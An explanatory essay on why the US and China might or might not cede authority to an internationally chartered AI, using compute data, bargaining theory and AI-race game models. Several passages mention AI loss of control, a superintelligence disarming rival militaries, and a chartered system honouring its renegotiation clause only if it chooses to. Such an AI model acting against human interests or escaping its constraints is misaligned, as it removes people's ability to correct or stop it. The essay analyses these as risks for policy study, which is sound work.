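# Why leading AI powers would or would not cede control to an internationally chartered AI

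## Who the leading AI powers are and what they would give up

A chartered AI is an artificial intelligence system that holds authority over some global affairs under a treaty, or under a mandate from a body such as the United Nations, and answers to no single state. Nobody has built one. Versions range from a system that would police one arms agreement to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that would govern the world. Any version with real power needs the consent of the states whose companies or agencies work at or near the frontier of AI. Today these leading AI powers are the United States and, some months behind, China. Each can refuse and keep developing its own AI. A state's outside option is what it expects to get by refusing, and it has no reason to accept a charter worth less to it than that.

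Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) supposes that one project is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy, and that superintelligence soon follows. The project must align the system to some constitution, and its own governing board is the obvious final authority over that constitution, including the power to amend it. If the project then gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival, its board is effectively a world government. A charter would settle beforehand who sits on that board and what it may decide. The likelihood of this scenario depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how few projects it is concentrated in, and Forethought concedes that nobody yet knows.

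### Who holds the computing power and the models

Other states cannot create such a system if the United States and China object. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and either country can veto a UN Security Council resolution. Other states would also have difficulty building the system, because most of the specialised chips that AI runs on and nearly all of the strongest models are in American or Chinese hands.

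Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported on 27 October 2026 in its running data collection *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) used the better-known figures of 75% and 15%, which date from May 2025, when Epoch AI compared the performance of large chip clusters. Because the two sets of figures measure different things, China's lower share in the newer data does not necessarily mean that it has lost ground.

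China's share is the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because little about them is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (a common yardstick) into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of nearly two million H100 equivalents. That is about 12% of the 17.1 million worldwide reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the two ways of estimating China's share agree fairly well.

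China's domestic chip production is not closing the gap with the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest data centres at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

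Companies, not the government, own the American share of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A charter that needed chips would therefore need a few companies to comply, and in practice the US government would have to be willing to compel them.

The gap in models is much narrower. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2,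 released six months earlier.

Some reports suggest that China has nearly closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models at 40% lower cost. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test published a week later, found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in a browser engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These tests covered only hacking, but they are evidence that Kimi K3 does not match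 the best American models in every area.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) had reported a similar figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. These percentages depend heavily on the test, because easy tests make the gap look smaller. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition mathematics problems, against 100% for the best American model, but only 41.7% against 80.1% on rewriting software in another programming language. Months are the better unit, and the newest estimate is also the least favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that the lag may reach nine months.

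The rest of the world might be able to charter an AI without the United States or China. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized economies could build competitive models if they pooled their resources. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that the European Union has planned five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Half a million chips would be about 3% of today's world total if each equalled one H100, though newer chips perform better. Abecassis and colleagues concede that matching American or Chinese scale is not feasible in the short term, so their case depends on using resources more cleverly. An international body could also obtain a model more cheaply by downloading one from China, where developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Either way, the AI would probably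 be somewhat weaker than the systems it was supposed to govern, which might be adequate for giving advice but not for overruling Washington or Beijing.

### What it means to cede control

To cede control is to give up the power to decide a matter alone, in a way that a state cannot take back at will. Whether a given charter asks for this depends on four questions:

1. Which matters does it cover?
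2. Who can outvote whom?
3. Can a state withdraw?
4. Who physically holds the chips and the model weights?

A charter's scope is its easiest part to define. It might cover only the size of training runs, or it might also cover trade, borders and armed force. Voting rules matter because an AI under a charter still answers to somebody, which in Forethought's account is the governing board. A state that can block the board's decisions has given up much less power than one that can be outvoted. Forethought thinks a worldwide democratic arrangement is unlikely because the United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for it might lead the US government to act alone.

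Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews how states can leave comparable treaties. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both let a party withdraw if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision. The UN Charter has no exit clause. When a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if all parties consent, if the parties meant to permit it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, under narrow conditions. Finke expects states to insist on a way out of any AI agreement because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly, and he warns that states may violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty.

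Even when a state has a legal right to leave a treaty, its practical ability to leave depends on who holds the hardware. A state with the data centres on its own soil and the weights on its own servers can leave even if the treaty forbids it, though its reputation will suffer and it may face sanctions. A state that has shipped its chips abroad may have the right to withdraw but lack the hardware to run its AI independently. Handing over weights is less of a constraint than handing over chips, because a state can keep a copy of the weights.

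### From adviser to ruler

An AI that only advises takes no power from governments. Even if it advises on everything from fisheries to nuclear doctrine, a government can ignore advice it dislikes without needing a vote or an exit clause. Governments could still come to depend on the advice. Abecassis and colleagues fear this for countries that rely on imported American or Chinese models, because the supplier can cut off the service and its values are built into the models. The danger is slight for the leading powers, which have their own models to consult.

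A state would give up somewhat more to an AI that monitors a treaty. To check a limit on training runs, the AI would need data from inside the data centres, and the state would lose secrecy that it may value highly for commercial and military reasons. The closest precedent is inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency under the NPT. Finke calls that degree of control by an international body unprecedented for a voluntary agreement, and attributes it to how strongly governments believed in the danger of nuclear war. The state would still make its own decisions. It could break the rule and, if caught, argue with other governments about the consequences, or it could shut the inspectors out.

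A state would begin to cede control once a chartered AI could enforce its decisions. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt a rival's development by withholding its key. If a chartered AI held such keys, it could stop a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without anyone's approval. Within that narrow scope the state would no longer decide alone, and announcing its withdrawal would not unlock the machines. It would need other chips and somewhere to put them, so it would have ceded control for at least as long as rebuilding takes. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, by Finke's account. That is more than half of China's average lag.

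An AI that rules and that no state can remove does worst on all four questions. Its remit is open-ended, no coalition can outvote it, and states have nowhere to withdraw to. Written safeguards do little to change this. Forethought recommends that any multilateral AGI project start under interim rules, with a binding promise to renegotiate them after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. But in the same note, Forethought describes a superintelligence that could disarm every other military power without bloodshed. A renegotiation clause would constrain such a system only if the system, or the people who direct it, chose to honour the clause.

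The United States and China would give up different things under the same charter. The United States would lose sole control over most of the world's AI computing power, along with the ability to ration it to others. China would lose secrecy and the hope of overtaking the United States, but it would gain a say over American machines that it has no other way to influence. If the AI's role were limited to enforcement, the United States would have more to lose, at least while the present shares of computing power last. If the AI were a ruler that could not be removed, the difference would nearly disappear, because each country would have handed over everything.

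### Fearon's bargaining model

Whether any of these charters could win consent is a bargaining question, and the standard model for it comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes the model as two parties who can either agree to divide a pot of resources or fight for all of it and destroy part of it in the process.

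Suppose that states A and B dispute 100 units of something both want. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units in the fighting. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so war destroys 20 units that a settlement would save. The bargaining range is every division that gives A between 50 and 70 units and B the rest, because each of these leaves neither state worse off than war and at least one better off. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the losses from fighting are *a* for A and *b* for B, A accepts any share of at least 100*p* − *a*, and B accepts any division that leaves A no more than 100*p* + *b*. The range is *a* + *b* units wide. A's strength shifts the range without closing it, so an American lead by itself justifies terms that favour America but does not justify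 refusing all terms.

Without an agreement on a chartered AI, states would develop AI on their own, which need not mean war. The costs of doing so are money, the danger that a rival attacks before it falls too far behind, and the chance of a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them. Formal models of the AI race are attempts to quantify these costs. Fearon's model fits this case imperfectly. Goldstein observes that the costs of conflict shrink as one side's superiority becomes extreme, so a state that is sure of a decisive advantage may see almost no range of agreements that both sides would prefer to developing AI on their own. The model also treats each state as a single actor, while in Washington and Beijing several people and institutions influence the decision.

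If a bargaining range nearly always exists, why do states fail to reach a deal? Fearon gave three reasons, one of which is private information. Suppose A still puts its chances at 60%, while B, which has a weapon A doesn't know about, puts its own at 65%. A now holds out for 50 units and B for 55, but only 100 are available. B could reveal the weapon, but that might make it less useful, and A would discount an unproven claim because B has an incentive to exaggerate. Rational states could resolve an honest disagreement by sharing what they know, but the incentive to bluff prevents this. In AI, published estimates of the gap already differ, and they rest largely on models that anyone can test.

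Another reason is the commitment problem. A bargain that would benefit both parties fails because one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break it, and no court can make states keep their word. This usually happens when the balance of power is shifting. If A and B agree today to split 100 into 60 for A and 40 for B, but B expects A to be strong enough soon to take 90, B may prefer to fight now, while fighting is still worth 30 to it, than to be left with 10 later.

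Finally, some prizes cannot be divided. If the 100 units come only as a whole, one side must get nothing, and that side does better by fighting. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because states can compensate the loser with a side-payment, something of value from outside the main terms, or they can draw lots. A draw weighted 60 to 40 gives A an expected 60 units and B an expected 40, and destroys nothing. Control over an AI that monitors or enforces can be divided, since negotiators can trade scope for votes, or an exit clause for custody of the chips. These become a single prize only if the AI is a ruler that nobody can remove, and a side-payment would then be of little use because the loser would have no way to collect it.

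## What a leading state expects from going it alone

A leading AI power that refuses a charter gambles, much as a state does when it goes to war in Fearon's model. The value of the gamble depends on the state's chance of building superintelligence first, what it would gain by doing so, and the risk that the race ends in a catastrophe that ruins both winner and loser. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so formal models are most useful for showing how much a decision changes when one of them changes.

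### How large a lead makes refusal worthwhile

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study an agreement between two powers to restrict dangerous AI development. Tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips would police it, either by proving what a chip had computed or by blocking forbidden work. Each power keeps to the agreement or secretly breaks it. Aarne and Petrie assume that a side which detects a breach abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows. Breaking the agreement then pays unless

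U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The 1 on the right is the value to each state of an equal agreement that both keep, and other outcomes are valued relative to it. U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive advantage without a catastrophe. A state with a U(W) of 2 values dominance twice as highly as the agreement. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in disaster for both sides, through loss of control, war or misuse. P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins given that it defected first. It depends mainly on how soon the other side notices. If detection is immediate, the odds stay at about 50-50, and they improve for the defector with every month of secret progress. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as zero, so neither adds anything to the left-hand side.

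Aarne and Petrie set U(W), the value of winning relative to the agreement, at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. The 1.5 is a compromise. Winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, but little more than the agreement if they cared only about keeping what they have. For P(doom), Aarne and Petrie started from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They went higher because the survey also covered futures in which states cooperate, and because respondents probably left out lesser disasters such as a war between great powers. With these values, defecting is better than the agreement only for a state whose chance of winning exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%.

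By the same arithmetic, a leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race and only 1 from an equal agreement, so it refuses to join. It would join if the agreement gave it about 8% more than equal terms would, or if it came to believe that P(doom) was close to 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could make concessions to win the leader over. The laggard would still be better off, since it expects only 0.27 from racing. The concessions needed are small at these values but grow quickly if dominance is worth more. With a U(W) of 3, the same leader expects 2.16 from the race.

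Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), because defecting is then worse than cooperating even for a state that is certain to win (P(W|D) = 1). The paper mistakenly gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than the paper's 67%, so the error makes cooperation look harder than it is. The error is more dangerous when U(W) is 4, because the paper puts the threshold at 25% and it should be 75%. With a 30% chance of catastrophe, a state sure of winning would still expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from defecting, nearly three times the value of the agreement.

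The method of enforcement also changes P(W|D). If the processors only report violations, the injured side can respond at once with all its chips. If they block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around the block gains a bigger lead because its rival's chips stay locked. Aarne and Petrie think this risk may make states less willing to sign. A chartered AI that controlled access to everyone's data centres would raise the same fear.

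### The same sum for a chartered AI

An agreement on restraint reduces a danger, whereas a chartered AI also brings a danger of its own. The system might fail, or a faction or a rival state might capture it. The following inequality extends Aarne and Petrie's reasoning to that case. It is an illustration and not a published result, and its numbers are invented. The leader accepts the charter if

(1 − *q*)*v* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*wg* + (1 − *w*)*l*).

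On the left, *q* is the risk that the chartered AI fails or falls into the wrong hands, and *v* is the value of the leader's place under a working charter, on the scale where an equal agreement is worth 1. On the right, *p* is the risk of catastrophe in a race, *w* is the leader's chance of winning it, and *g* and *l* are the values of winning and losing.

Suppose that *p* is 0.2, *w* is 0.8, *g* is 1.5 and *l* is 0.1. The race is then worth 0.8 × (1.2 + 0.02) = 0.976 to the leader. If the charter's risk, *q*, is 5%, *v* must be at least 1.03, slightly more than the value of an equal place, which is 1. If *q* is 20%, *v* must be at least 1.22. In that case *p* and *q* are equal and cancel out, so the leader demands the same terms as it would if neither the race nor the charter were risky, however much it fears AI. If *q* is above 35%, no terms will do, because a place under the charter can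 hardly be worth more to the leader than outright victory, and even 1.5 discounted by that risk is less than 0.976. Evidence that the system works would therefore reduce what the other states have to offer. If it lowered the leader's estimate of *q* from 20% to 5%, they would have to offer only 0.03 more than an equal place, instead of 0.22 more.

Aarne and Petrie concede that scoring defeat by a rival the same as destruction by AI is unrealistic, and that a higher score for defeat would make racing more tempting. The change matters most to the laggard. If *l*, the value of losing, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the leader's expectation from the race rises only from 0.98 to 1.04, but that of a laggard with a 20% chance of winning rises from 0.30 to 0.56. A Chinese government that expected to live tolerably well after an American victory would have less reason to make concessions for a charter.

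### When the laggard is the one that refuses

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence and finds that the laggard is often the one that holds out. Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the eventual winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms each state by an amount *C*, which can be larger than 1 because extinction may be far worse than victory is good. The capability gap between the states determines their odds of winning, and a state that races while the other pauses improves its odds by an amount that depends on a measure of uncertainty, *σ*.

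There are four resulting "worlds." In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each would pause if the other did and race if the other raced. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The formulas give the following ranges for *C* when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1).

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
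|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 80% | below 2.9 | never | 2.9 to 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Subversion needs a large lead, of about 79% or more at these settings, and a catastrophe bad enough to deter the frontrunner but not the laggard. If a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning pauses while the laggard races, its chance drops to 67%, but it runs no risk of causing a catastrophe itself. The laggard's chance rises from 10% to 33%, and since a safe loss is worth nothing to it, it has little to lose by racing. Stafford and Trager have modelled one remedy, in which the frontrunner shares technology with the laggard.

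The leader refuses in Aarne and Petrie's model and the laggard refuses in Roussel and colleagues' model because only the second agreement preserves the lead. Aarne and Petrie's equal agreement cancels it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that both pause keep their original odds, so the frontrunner still expects to win, only more safely. A charter that stopped dangerous training runs but left chips and models where they are would resemble the pause, and China would be the likelier objector. The United States would be the likelier objector to a charter that gave every member equal use of a single superintelligence, because that would cancel its lead.

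Restraint becomes easier if winning matters less. At even odds, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the harm a catastrophe must cause before mutual restraint becomes possible, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling *σ* has about the same effect. In the formula, *σ* measures how poorly a lead predicts the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formula assumes that one of the two states always wins.

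They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI summit, and the safety institutes that followed. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but weak evidence about *C*, which compares the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of supremacy. A government can set up a safety institute and still value supremacy more than avoiding a catastrophe.

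### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The usual argument for racing is that the choice is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. On this view, the United States should race if China races, to avoid falling behind, and also if China holds back, to get ahead, so a Chinese promise of restraint would not change the US decision.

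*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) replies that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In the paper's example, both states get 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. A state should still race if its rival races, but not if its rival holds back. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, which is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification would be enough. The argument depends mostly on the payoff for racing alone being so much lower than the payoff for mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from one in nine to one in two.

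Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence has a low expected payoff even if its advocates are right about how powerful it would be. If superintelligence would overwhelm any military, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. The leader could avoid this only if its rival did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project, or expected to win, and in the last case the race would be too close to leave time for caution. Gaining such an advantage would also require extremely fast progress, which makes loss of control more likely. Whoever controlled the system could also use it against their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy. All these dangers grow with the power of the system, so a leader cannot consistently assume an enormous advantage and modest risks.

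Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead because 10% is the smaller risk. A state in this position will not hold back out of fear of AI unless it also has some assurance about what its rival will do.

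Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a country gains more by hurrying alone than it loses from the added danger, which both camps could in principle estimate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that the first country to build AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either hurries. Two countries that develop at the normal pace have equal odds of being first. If only one hurries, the other's chance falls to *x*, so hurrying alone gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, restraint by both sides is stable once they coordinate on it. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 but not if it is 25. Root (2026),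 in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

In these games, the two countries are identical, and Abraham and colleagues also assume that both have the same information and see the same risks. A leading state faces a harder problem, because it may accept that mutual restraint beats a mutual race and still reject a charter that takes away its lead. A trust dilemma is also a better argument for a chartered AI that monitors compliance than for one that rules the two countries. Each side in such a game lacks assurance that the other will hold back, and monitoring could supply it. If that is enough to stop the race, they don't need an AI that rules them.

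### What the winner would win

Every estimate so far depends on the value of winning, and there are good reasons to think that enthusiasts for racing set it too high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would by itself be decisive. Progress may be continuous, so that a state at capability level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs. A follower can also steal the leader's model, since AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would withstand a determined operation by the most capable states. Rivals might also sabotage the leading project. If AI began to improve itself fast enough to open a huge lead, the leader would be more likely to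 lose control of it, in which case no state would have the advantage.

How much these doubts matter depends on the speed of AI progress. If progress is steady, the United States' lead of seven to nine months over China is too short to secure dominance. But if AI systems take over AI research and do years of work in months, the same lead could be decisive, provided the United States keeps its model secure and under control.

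Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument in payoffs, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, racing alone gives 4, a mutual race gives 2 and being left behind gives 0. They then lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 to reflect its dangers, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant, because it does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against a rival that races. A state with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. Restraint is the better choice only if cooperation is worth more than racing alone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do argue that cooperation brings further benefits, such as joint safety research.

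Fearon, who developed the bargaining model, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need a great many things to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Even a state with no AGI would be too dangerous to invade if it could still destroy some of the invader's cities. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. Forethought's scenario of bloodless disarmament assumes powers of that order, so his argument makes such an outcome less likely but does not rule it out.

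If Fearon is right, winning is worth less and losing is less terrible. If *g* falls to 1.2 and *l* rises to 0.6 in the chartered-AI inequality, with the other values unchanged and a 5% risk of failure in the charter, the leader accepts any *v* above 0.91 and the laggard any above 0.61. An equal deal then satisfies both, because the leader's minimum is below 1 even though its chance of winning is still 80%. However, if no state can dominate the others, the world has less need of a common authority to prevent domination, which weakens the case for a charter.

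Governments will act on what they believe winning would bring, whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that the fear that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm its enemies could provoke an attack even if no such power is possible. In a negotiation, the mistake would more often lead a government to demand too much, because a president who expects superintelligence to deliver lasting supremacy will refuse terms that a better-informed one would accept.

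### Agreeing before anyone knows the winner

A leading state will demand more as it becomes more confident of winning, so there is a case for settling terms early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could commit now to a deal in which whoever wins the race respects the other's sovereignty and shares the benefits. They argue that each would agree because it would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They call this uncertainty about who will win the veil of ignorance, a term philosophers use for choosing rules before knowing which position one will hold. Once superintelligence exists, the winner is known and has no incentive to share.

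A state's preference for a sure 20% of the world over a 20% chance of controlling all of it depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional share is worth less to the state than the one before. The two options are equal on average, so a state that valued power in strict proportion to its amount would be indifferent between them. As a simple illustration of diminishing returns, let the value of a share be its square root. Control of everything is then worth 1, so the gamble is worth 0.2, while a sure 20% is worth about 0.45.

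Under the same assumption, the leader has a strong claim. A state that is 80% sure of winning values the gamble at 0.8, so it would accept no less than a guaranteed 64% share, since the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. It would therefore reject an equal split. The laggard, with its 20% chance, would settle for 4%, which leaves 32% of the total to bargain over. This range narrows as the race becomes more one-sided, from half the total when the odds are even to less than a tenth when the leader's chance reaches 95%.

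Without diminishing returns, when the value of a share is proportional to its size, the two states' minimum demands are 80% and 20%, which leave nothing to gain from a deal. Returns can even increase if a state cares enough about coming first. If the value of a share is its square, for example, the leader demands 89% and the laggard 45%, and no division can satisfy both. In the proportional case, the danger of the race itself can make an agreement possible. A 20% risk of catastrophe lowers the minimum demands to 64% and 16%, which leaves a fifth of the total to bargain over.

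States may not value extra resources the way people value extra money. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that most people have diminishing returns to money, and cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which set relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast the value of extra wealth declines, at 1.4. A square-root utility function has a relative risk aversion of only 0.5. A leader as cautious as the guidelines assume, with an 80% chance of getting 99% of everything and a 20% chance of getting 1%, would accept a guaranteed 16% instead. It is hard to imagine an American president doing so. The guidelines describe people weighing changes in their own wealth, whereas governments also compete for rank and security, where one side's gain is often the other's loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that cooperation could create such abundance that a smaller share would amount to more in absolute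 terms than a state could expect from winning the contest. That argument is persuasive for incomes and medicine but less so for military power, whose worth depends on how much the rival has.

### What each side believes about the lead

Two states can also fail to agree because both are too optimistic about winning. Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 80% and Beijing puts its own at 45%, although an estimate consistent with Washington's would give Beijing 20%. Suppose also that both value power in proportion to its amount and see a 20% risk of catastrophe in the race. Washington then demands at least 0.8 × 80% = 64% of the total and Beijing at least 0.8 × 45% = 36%. These demands add up to 100%, so neither state expects to gain from a deal that meets both, and if either were any more optimistic, no agreement would be possible. Diminishing returns to power would leave more room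 for error. If each state valued power by the square root of its amount, the same beliefs would produce minimum demands of 41% and 13%.

Evidence could correct such optimism, but much of it is secret, because a company's internal systems may be well ahead of those it has released. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the effect of this gap in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two developers choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed, and a risk of disaster appears whenever the more capable developer gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both always race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and both can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each developer expects of the other. The developers in the model are firms, but Fudenberg and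 Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

They then let each developer hide its progress until it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. Whatever the delay, restraint fails if the risk is low and can survive if the risk is high enough. For intermediate risks, restraint holds only if the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The delay acts like slow detection in Aarne and Petrie's model, where slow detection raises P(W|D).

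Roussel and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that more uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of ignorance. If neither state knows who is ahead, both should put their odds near 50%. Behind this veil of ignorance, neither has much of a claim to special terms. If each state knows its own position but can only guess at the other's, they have the private information that Fearon blamed for wars. The AI race looks more like the second case. American companies know what their unreleased models can do, and Beijing knows how many chips it has that foreign analysts cannot count.

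Sarah Kreps, in the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states cannot judge one another's capabilities, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed leads developers to neglect safety. Transparency also carries a risk that falls mainly on the leader. To prove a hidden lead, Washington would have to show Chinese inspectors what American companies have not released, and the inspectors might learn enough to help China catch up. A leader whose advantage is smaller than others suppose would also have reason to refuse inspection, because the results would weaken its bargaining position. Beijing therefore could not tell from a refusal whether the American lead was larger or smaller than it appeared.

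## Why promises made before a transfer of power may not hold after it

Even if Washington and Beijing settled their disagreement about the lead and found a charter that both preferred to a race, they might not sign it. Moving real authority to a common AI changes what each state can do if the others break their word. This creates a commitment problem both for the state that hands over control and for the states that receive a share of it.

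### How a shift in power ruins a bargain

In a simple example, two states divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. The older power has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but, because its rival is growing fast, only a 10% chance next year. Each side loses 10 units if they fight, and the winner of a war this year takes all 200 units. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units to the older power and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to its rival. Both would do better by splitting each year's units 70 to 30, which would give them 140 and 60.

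The rising state cannot make that promise credible. Next year it could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 units by fighting, so it will leave the older power no more than 20, whatever it says now. Even if it gives up all 100 units this year, the older power can count on only 120 in total, less than the 130 it expects from war. So the older power attacks, although both states know that a better deal exists.

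Each side has a minimum it can secure by force, and the surplus is what remains of the total after both receive their minimums. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the rising state's minimum grows by more than the surplus from one period to the next. In the example, the surplus is 200 − 130 − 50 = 20, but the rising state's minimum grows by 30, from 50 to 80. If its chance of winning next year were 80% instead of 90%, its minimum would grow by only 20, to 70. That would equal the surplus, and the rising state could offer just enough to avoid war.

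Neither side in the example lies or misjudges the other. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that even if a declining state expects no attack, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Before 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had strong reason to do so, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way.

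In trade, a state can answer a broken promise by breaking one of its own, and because both sides expect to keep trading, they have reason to keep their word. That does not work if one breach can destroy the victim. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither could retaliate if the other shot him in the back. A state would be similarly unable to retaliate against a rival that had gained a decisive advantage.

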